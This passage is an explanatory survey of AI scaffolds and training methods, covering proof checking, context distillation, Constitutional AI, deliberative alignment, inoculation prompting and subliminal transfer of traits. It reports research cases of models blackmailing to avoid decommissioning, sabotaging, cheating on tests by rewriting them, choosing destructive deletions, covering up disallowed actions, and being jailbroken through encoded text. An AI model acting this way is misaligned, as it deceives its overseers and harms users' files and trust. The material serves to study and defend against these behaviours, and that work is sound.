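In September it settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that such a flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent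 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

AlphaProof used Lean to check steps during the search and to select proofs for training. The Navier–Stokes work used it only after the agents had a complete argument. A proof checker used this way checks the output at runtime and does not change the model's weights. It requires extra work for each theorem, but it does not miss the same errors that the model tends to miss.

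This kind of translation used to be a serious obstacle. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that machine-checked proofs were extremely tedious to write until very recently, and thinks OpenAI's simultaneous release of a Lean version has received too little attention.

In the next large release, on October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others repaired, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

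Even a complete Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. If a translator accidentally includes a condition that no number can satisfy, any claim about "all such numbers" is true, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. In 2024, people wrote the formal statements of the contest problems. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the match takes much less work than checking a proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

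Writing a proof in Lean also does not explain it to readers. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen found that one of the papers spent many words on routine setup and introduced its key idea deep in the text without comment. The Lean version did not help him understand it. For its release on October 26, OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to study the new results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as a form of "raw research data".

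### Two forecasts about scaffolds

Some researchers expect stronger models to make most scaffolds unnecessary. They often cite Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge into programs, but general methods with more computation eventually did better. Brown made a practical version of this argument to Sequoia Capital. After years of working on specialized programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy, he no longer thought that building a system for one task was the best use of time, because AI was improving so quickly.

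Matei Zaharia and colleagues argued the opposite in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024). They imagined a model that solves 30 percent of programming contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35 percent, while a system that uses the existing model to sample many programs and tests them might reach 80 percent. They also argued that developers can control and check a system more easily than a model alone.

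The Olympiad results support Sutton's prediction about built-in knowledge, since within a year general models no longer needed the hand translation or the geometry engine. But Sutton named search, along with learning, as a method that keeps improving with more computation, and both 2025 entries searched by exploring solutions in parallel. His argument therefore applies less well to a scaffold that mainly lets a model try more often. Brown's position is also milder than the forecast suggests. He said that narrow systems can far surpass general ones in some areas, and that a general model may do better combined with a formal one.

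The July 2026 results fit both forecasts. RedNote's model and Huawei's contest-specific system both got the highest possible score, so researchers can no longer use the contest to tell whether the extra parts help. 钟 still sees Huawei's result as evidence for pairing general models with specialized agents.

The shrinking advantage of elaborate coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified has the same measurement problem, because a gain in points has to shrink as scores approach 100 percent. The share of failures that a scaffold removes is a fairer measure. Voting removed 34 percent of DeepSeek-R1's failures on AIME. On the spatial biology test, the richest scaffold removed 38 percent of the failures that Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, had with the smallest scaffold. The tests and scaffolds differ too much to establish a trend, but these results do not suggest that scaffolds stopped helping as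 soon as models improved.

In research mathematics, the amount of computation per result fell sharply within a month. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, 6,500 to 130,000 times fewer than the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. They conclude that no 10,000-agent swarm could have been involved.

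This is weaker evidence than it looks that a better model can replace a large scaffold, because the problems were different and Navier–Stokes was among the most famous in mathematics. The October average also seems to leave out failures. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get results on 372. If each failure took as much computation as a success, each result took about 32 hours of Pro thinking, not three. The amount of computation also does not show how it was organized, so a few cooperating agents could still have done the work.

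Released models also solved at least one of the August problems without a scaffold. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an observer who noted that two released models had since proved in ordinary chat that nonsofic groups exist, a long-open question in algebra. But by then people knew that AI could settle the question, which removes much of the work of choosing what to ask.

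Scaffolds that supply a method, such as AlphaGeometry's rules, seem easiest for a stronger model to replace. Scaffolds that let a model make more attempts tend to stop helping on old problems but help again on harder ones. A proof checker's value depends less on how weak the model is, because a reader who cannot follow a proof still wants to know whether it is right. Better models have also made proof checkers easier to use. Astra, for example, wrote the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean in less than a day.

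## Written rules and critique loops trained into conduct

The scaffolds described so far mostly help a model solve harder problems, but developers also use scaffolds to make a model behave better. They can write rules into its prompt, show it sample conversations with a helpful and honest assistant, or have a critic review each answer before a user reads it. Between 2021 and 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI published three methods for training a model to keep the better behavior without the rules, samples or critic.

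### A prompt moved into the weights

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, worked with models that Anthropic had trained only to predict text. They began each conversation with a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The models continued in the same manner. The prompted models also got better at picking the less harmful of two responses, although none of the invented conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

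The prompt filled about four fifths of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once, and processing it took extra computation. Training a model on the text of the prompt would save this space, but the effect differs from giving the model the prompt to read. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. A model trained on that sequence does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it quickly picks up the pattern when it sees the start of a count.

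Askell and colleagues wanted the effect of having just read the prompt, so they trained the student to reduce

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the student. KL is the divergence that also measures how far best-of-eight selection shifts a model's answers. The student reads X without the prompt and learns to predict each token as the original model would with the prompt in front of it. This method is context distillation.

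The researchers used their largest model, with 52 billion weights, as the teacher. Half of the texts came from ordinary training data and half from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. For every token, the researchers saved the teacher's 50 most likely predictions and combined all others into a 51st category. They then trained students of several sizes to match these predictions.

In the larger models, context distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. Human evaluators preferred the prompted model to its distilled version about 53 percent of the time, which suggests a small loss. But they preferred the 52-billion-weight model to one a quarter of its size only 55 percent of the time, so they may have missed subtle differences.

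Anthropic soon dropped context distillation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) explains that reinforcement learning improved the company's models so much more that context distillation added little. Later methods have revived the idea of giving the teacher text that the student never sees, as with the hints Cursor used to train Composer 2.5.

### Critique and revision

Constitutional AI replaces the sample conversations with written principles. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will also help with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea.

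The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles and drew one principle at random for each critique and revision. They collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 requests meant to provoke harmful answers. They then trained a model on the requests and the revised answers, leaving out the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

When the researchers skipped the critiques and asked directly for a revision, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models did about equally well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from prompting for a better answer rather than from finding specific faults. The researchers kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

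A second stage used reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a feedback model chose between them according to a principle, such as which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A scorer trained on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness supplied the reward.

Human evaluators rated the final models less harmful than models trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. The first stage alone did not achieve this. The final models were also almost never evasive. Earlier models often gave stock refusals, partly because Anthropic's evaluators had rewarded those responses.

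The finished model keeps the less harmful answers that the critique step led to, but it does not criticize its answers before giving them. Too much reinforcement learning also added faults, making models overly harsh or leading them to attach stock reassurances to most answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is another case of training too hard against an imperfect scorer. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting principles to discourage overreaction and by training on the feedback model's probabilities instead of a simple choice between two answers.

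### A policy recalled in the reasoning

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training data, but the student never reads them and has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and how to apply them. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model a set of safety-related requests, each with the relevant part of OpenAI's policy in the prompt, and the model wrote a chain of thought that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model that could also see the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so the model had to learn the rules to predict reasoning that cited them.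 Finally, the same judge supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a message in a simple code, with each letter shifted 13 places, and tells it not to print the decoded text. o1 decodes the message in its reasoning and finds a request for a payment method that the police can't trace. It then refers to the policy against helping people break the law, identifies the message as an attempt to trick it, and refuses.

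According to OpenAI, o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Models usually improve on one of these at the expense of the other. But o1 differs from the other models in many ways, so it might have handled tricky requests better even without reading a policy.

Others have used the same approach with a separate teacher. *STAR-1* (2025) sorted requests into eight categories of harm, wrote a policy for each based on AI companies' published rules, and gave DeepSeek-R1 the requests with the matching policies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses on the training data. It also attributes the students' unsafe behavior to their base models, which suggests that training on good reasoning does not fully replace earlier tendencies.

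### Training on cases or on reasons

A model may behave well on the kinds of request it was trained on and badly elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had misbehaved. In one, the model works as an agent that reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to decommission the model and is having an affair, which gives it a way to blackmail him. Other dilemmas test whether it will sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime.

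Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text and continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character.

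The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in similar dilemmas, but this helped little. They then generated new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training, as in context distillation. In these examples, the AI was more likely to discuss its values instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior on the three fictional dilemmas.

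| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written under extra instructions | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses take larger actions without human approval. The model discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible. These conversations look much less like the test, but they worked as well as a set 28 times larger.

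The model trained on advice also did best overall on Anthropic's broader automated audit, which covers many kinds of misbehavior, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior there. The dilemma test alone would have made both models look equally improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

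In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each response with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, a later and much more detailed document than the 16 principles, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, training on the advice reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 19 percent. The rewriting resembles the revision loop of Constitutional AI, and the student benefited from it without having to carry out the loop itself.

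Anthropic also trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of this text, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Model Spec Midtraining, a related method listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaches a model its written specification first so that later alignment training generalizes better.

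Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same thing with the test-like cases, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. It is unclear how widely the better methods generalize, because the evidence for them comes from a few fictional dilemmas and a finite audit, mostly on small and medium-sized models.

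Models' conduct outside these tests is less reassuring. Anthropic had used the methods for every production model since Opus 4.5, but Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

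### Asking for bad behavior during training

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, in which the training examples themselves contain bad behavior. The researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that return whatever value the visible test expects without solving the problem. Ordinary training on these solutions teaches the model to cheat, so they added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that works only on the given test, and removed it when they used the model.

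The resulting model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It probably learned from these examples to write valid code and follow requests, but not to cheat by default.

One explanation is that training mostly teaches a model what it would not already have done. Suppose a model writes a cheating solution with probability 0.05 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after a prompt that asks for one. The training loss on that solution, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, is 3.0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Because the instruction already makes cheating likely, training changes the weights little.

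The same reasoning explains why context distillation and deliberative alignment remove the helpful prompt before training. If the rules stayed in the prompt, good answers would already be likely, and the model would learn little. Kutasov and colleagues instead put an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved responses. This lowered misbehavior further, presumably because the model had to learn to behave well despite the instruction.

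Wichers and colleagues found that the more an instruction brought out the bad behavior before training, the better it usually protected against it. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the Qwen model cheat before training, yet they still worked. The explanation above can't account for this. The model may instead have learned during training to connect cheating with the instruction.

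The method is also sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, where the model learned to agree with users about math problems, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models connect the behavior with the instruction. It builds on *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025), which studied a model trained on insecure code. Such training can cause misbehavior in conversations unrelated to code. Tan and colleagues reduced this by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehavior returned under harmless prompts, such as one telling the model that it is a "maximally truth-seeking AI".

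In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave his name as their own in 31 percent of responses to questions in a particular format. They then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven gave his name in at most 1 percent of responses when the prompt was absent. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100 percent, and it was often substantial with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely among the models, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior.

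Inoculation in these cases changed the behavior from a general tendency into one that depends on the prompt. A company building a product on the model could accidentally write a prompt that triggers it, and standard tests without such a prompt would miss it.

The problem was smaller when models learned from their own outputs. After GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt brought out misbehavior in 11.6 percent of responses, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the answers. Harmless and opposite prompts brought out none. In other experiments, including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for its production models, where it has used inoculation prompting, probably involves both. Dubiński and colleagues still found some misbehavior in every variation, and one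 of the models they tested did not benefit from learning from its own outputs.

### Prompts and trained conduct compared

Anyone can read the instructions in a prompt or the 16 principles of Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues consider the readability of the principles an advantage over tens of thousands of human judgments that nobody can summarize. But reading the principles would not have revealed that the trained model would tell users they were valued. Developers have to discover such habits by testing the model.

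A prompt, like the scorer in the best-of-eight case, is easier to correct than trained conduct, and more training may not fully undo the old behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterward, the model almost never misbehaved on ordinary questions, but it did so ten times as often when a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. The higher rate was still only 0.41 percent, though the model had never misbehaved in this way before the insecure-code training.

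Trained conduct takes up no space in the context, and it remains when a prompt is missing or a user's message is designed to get around the rules. It can also do more than a prompt added later. Wichers and colleagues trained models on bad examples in the usual way and added a safety instruction only when using them. This worked worse against cheating in code than every inoculation prompt they tried, and it helped only slightly against flattery.

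Developers can combine the two. Askell and colleagues trained a model on the text of their prompt, then found that adding two sample conversations removed much of context distillation's advantage over this simpler training. A critic used in training can also stay in place afterward. A company could keep running a judge like OpenAI's on finished answers and update the judge's copy of the policy without retraining the main model, though it would pay for another model call each time.

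Deliberative alignment has some of the benefits of both, because the policy is in the weights but the model writes out how it applies the policy, so a reader can see when it has picked the wrong rule. This depends on the model continuing to reason in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and he worries that reading a model's text will catch fewer problems. Such a model might also apply a policy, or decide to ignore it, without showing this in the text.

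## Unintended behaviors that pass to the student

Constitutional AI and the methods that followed it train a model to behave in ways its developers chose, but distillation can also pass on unintended behavior. Sometimes a careful reader could find this behavior in the training data, such as in a solution that cheats on a test. But a student can also pick up a teacher's preference from data that contains no mention of it.

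### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model in its prompt that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named cats as its favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as a typical reply. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in an open Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

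The experiment resembles context distillation, except that the student was trained only on the numbers the teacher generated, not on the teacher's probabilities for each token.

Other researchers have since found the effect in many kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in all eight of its new training tasks, but the strength varied widely. Preferences for all nine animals transferred strongly through one task built on sequences of names. Through summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. The paper does not establish why.

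Checking the meaning of the training text does not stop the transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher with a strong preference for a certain animal paraphrased texts without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through a judge's scores. A scorer like the one in the best-of-eight system might therefore pass on its own unrelated traits along with its ratings of the answers.

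The trait can also show up in images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on number sequences and then used them to interpret an image generator's text prompts. The generator drew the student's preferred animal more often than it did when the original model interpreted the prompts, but preferences for colors and styles did not carry over.

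### Why a shared starting point matters

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical argument for this.

Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and a little training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs then change by about J · Δ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, using squared error as its loss, its weights move by

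s = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two movements weight by weight and adding up the products shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · s = η · |J · Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never has a component opposite to the teacher's, whatever the text is about. If Δ came from training the teacher to favor cats, the step will usually make the student favor them slightly more too.

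A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how training on unrelated data can pass a preference to the student. The model's answer to number questions is a + b, and its preference for cats is a. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher on cats raises its a to 0.1, so its number answer also becomes 0.1. Training the student only on number questions, until it also answers 0.1, raises both of its weights equally, to 0.05 each. Its preference for cats is then 0.05, half the teacher's. If the student were built differently, with a − b as its preference for cats, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

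The argument assumes identical starting weights, small weight changes and a student that matches the teacher's full outputs. Real students take many training steps and see only sampled text. The argument also assumes that the teacher got its trait from training, but the cat-loving teacher got its trait from a prompt, and its weights never changed. The argument covers that case only if the prompt changes the model's outputs much as a small weight change would.

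Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Many experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. A July 2026 post cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) argues instead that the effect appears with add-ons of every size, given the right learning rate and enough data.

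Safety-related behavior can pass to a student in the same way as a preference for cats. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered the internal state of two teachers by varying amounts and trained students only on harmless data from them. They then tested the students on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. The altered behavior passed to the students of both teachers. With Llama-2, it passed abruptly once the alteration exceeded a certain strength.

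### A teacher that prefers to delete

An agent's hidden preference can affect people's files and accounts. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher a habit of deleting things and tested whether it could pass to a student through records of safe tasks.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, such as handling a file that contained attack code. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results in a log. Its prompt listed deletion tools, but none of the safe tasks required them. The researchers discarded every plan that named such a tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "remov", "clean" and "flush". They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans, about 145 on average, or 1,600 words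 in total.

The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules. The agent could delete the account or do something reversible, such as suspending it or flagging it for review. The researchers recorded the first substantive action, ignoring any exploration before it. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model.

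Some of this increase came from the trained teacher's shorter plans, not from anything specific to deletion. The original model wrote plans of about 65 words with three or four tool calls, while the trained teacher's plans had 9 to 14 words and usually one call. A student that learns to commit to one action immediately will sometimes choose a destructive one. To measure the effect of the short format, Dang and colleagues trained two control teachers, one on random harmless tasks and the other on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The students of both control teachers learned the same short format.

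The researchers also built an environment in which tool calls took effect and the agent saw their output, for up to eight turns. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Destructive action first, single turn | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
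| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

When agents could investigate before acting, the control students behaved much like the original model, but the students of the deleting teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 22.7 percentage points more of their episodes than the closest control did. This is the best evidence that the habit itself transferred, because this environment largely removes the effect of the format.

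The size of the effect is much less certain. In the single-turn test, the three training runs gave rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. A language model then audited the filtered plans and found one call to a deletion tool that the filter had missed. When the researchers retrained without that plan, the lowest of the three rates rose from 8.8 to 27.8 percent. Removing one destructive example is unlikely to make a student more destructive, so the increase mostly reflects chance variation between runs.

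Filtering may itself help pass the habit to the student. The filter discarded 84 percent of the plans in the run that produced the most destructive student and 39 percent in the run that produced the least destructive one. If the teacher tends to choose deletion on certain tasks, the filter removes more of the plans for those tasks, so the remaining tasks form a pattern even though each remaining plan is harmless. But a more strongly biased teacher would also have more plans discarded, and across ten conditions the link between heavy filtering and destructive students was not statistically significant. With larger models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter kept most of the data and the habit still transferred.

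Simple imitation does not explain the result. The actions in the surviving plans were milder than those in the closest control's plans, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not find what transmits the habit and suggest that it may not be anything in the text, because training moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

That explanation fits poorly with one of their own results. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions first in 25.5 percent of trials, up from 16.2 percent before training, even though the two models started from different weights. However, the researchers ran the controls only with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the random-task teacher alone raised the rate by 15.2 points. The Qwen student's 9.3-point rise could therefore come entirely from the format.

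Other versions of the experiment gave weaker results. In a test of writing shell commands, which had only 20 tasks, four of five kinds of student favored the teacher's preferred command, `chmod`, more than the original model did. On TerminalBench, where agents work in a real command line, the teacher habitually gave every user full permission to read, change and run a file. The student did this first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed any permissions, while the original model never did. A single round of testing cannot distinguish this result from chance, so the researchers do not rely on it.

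One teacher learned to destroy things only when a certain phrase was present, but it did not pass this habit to its students, which behaved like the original model with or without the phrase. This is only weak evidence that hidden triggers don't transfer, because this teacher had learned its habit less firmly than the other teachers had learned theirs. In its weakest run, it chose destruction first in 18.4 percent of the trials that contained the phrase.

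Ordinary testing would probably have missed the deletion habit. The students scored within 3 points of the original model on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, and they nearly always obeyed when a prompt forbade destruction. The habit appeared in ambiguous cases, where the gap between the student and the original model depended on the number of harmless alternatives. With one alternative, the student chose destruction 82.7 percent of the time and the original model 77.2 percent. With five, the rates were 49.9 and 9.2 percent.

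Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous scenarios instead of relying on inspecting the data. Inspecting the student's weights might also help. Amjith and colleagues' weight lens method identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, including traits that never appeared in the student's images. But their students learned simple preferences, and a habit that emerges only in ambiguous situations may be harder to recognize.

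### Cheating that passes the filter

Some unwanted behavior is plainly visible in the training data, but a filter that checks only whether a run passed its tests also keeps runs that passed by tampering with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment to study what happens next. The model has to solve a Countdown problem, reaching a target from given numbers, by filling in a program file. It can edit both this file and a second one containing the test, so it can solve the problem, change the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers also checked the arithmetic against the original problem, so they knew exactly how often a model cheated.

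OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions to serve as training examples. Without being asked to, it sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. The filter kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of these were cheats. Khalifa and colleagues trained smaller models on these solutions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

Without the o4-mini examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, while the other six got better at the game. After training on the examples, several of those six began to cheat within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96.3 percent of problems with greedy decoding and 85 percent with normal sampling. The models almost never cheated just before reinforcement learning began, so testing the distilled students at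 that point would have found nothing wrong.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller Qwen model, which had discovered cheating on its own, changed the target number instead.

Models differed greatly in how readily they learned to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after training on the examples. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20 percent of the time after training on the original examples, but about 80 percent of the time when 5 percent of a set of 2,000 examples were cheats. Three models trained on sets of 2,000 examples with 5, 10 or 20 percent cheats generally started cheating sooner as the share rose.

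The behavior spread beyond the game. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the researchers measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for instance by copying expected answers into the code. That share rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 percent for a Qwen model specialized in code. A small language model judged which solutions cheated, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact figures are less reliable than the increase.

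When the researchers used a better filter to remove the cheats from the examples before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model almost never cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78 percent of problems honestly, more than under any other remedy. Instructions forbidding the model to touch the tests also reduced cheating, but the stricter version reduced honest solutions to zero. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behavior during training, nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the instruction, but it hurt honest performance early in training and the model only partly recovered. Reducing the reward for cheating worked better, and it requires only a program that detects when the model has edited a file it should not touch.

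This filter worked because the cheats were visible and the correct answers were easy to check. In agent tasks with real software, a trainer can usually check for edited test files but not for every way of passing a test without fixing the problem. Filtering the examples also would not have protected the two models that learned to cheat without them.

### Refusals that fade during agent training

A student can also behave worse after training on data that contains no bad behavior. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained several models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing or code writing, then tested them on both harmful and ordinary tasks. The table shows the percentages before and after training.

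| Model and kind of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
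| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, even though GLM and Qwen refused slightly more harmful web tasks than before. These two had rarely refused before training, so they probably failed at many harmful tasks because they lacked skills that the training then gave them. The Llama model's results on code are harder to explain this way, because it became no better at ordinary tasks, yet its completion rate on harmful ones rose by 22.7 points and it almost stopped refusing.

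The researchers traced part of the change to the first few words of a response. Before training, every refusal by the Llama model on harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, the model was much more likely to open with words that started the task. When the researchers forced the trained model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 percent.

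They then developed PING, a method that has a language model propose many opening phrases and keeps the one that best balances refusing harmful tasks with completing ordinary ones. The chosen phrases raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percent for web tasks and 44.6 percent for code, while reducing performance on ordinary tasks by only 1.8 percent. In effect, PING restores the missing safeguard through the scaffold, so anyone who runs the model's weights without the added phrase gets the less careful agent.

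### When outsiders distill a commercial model

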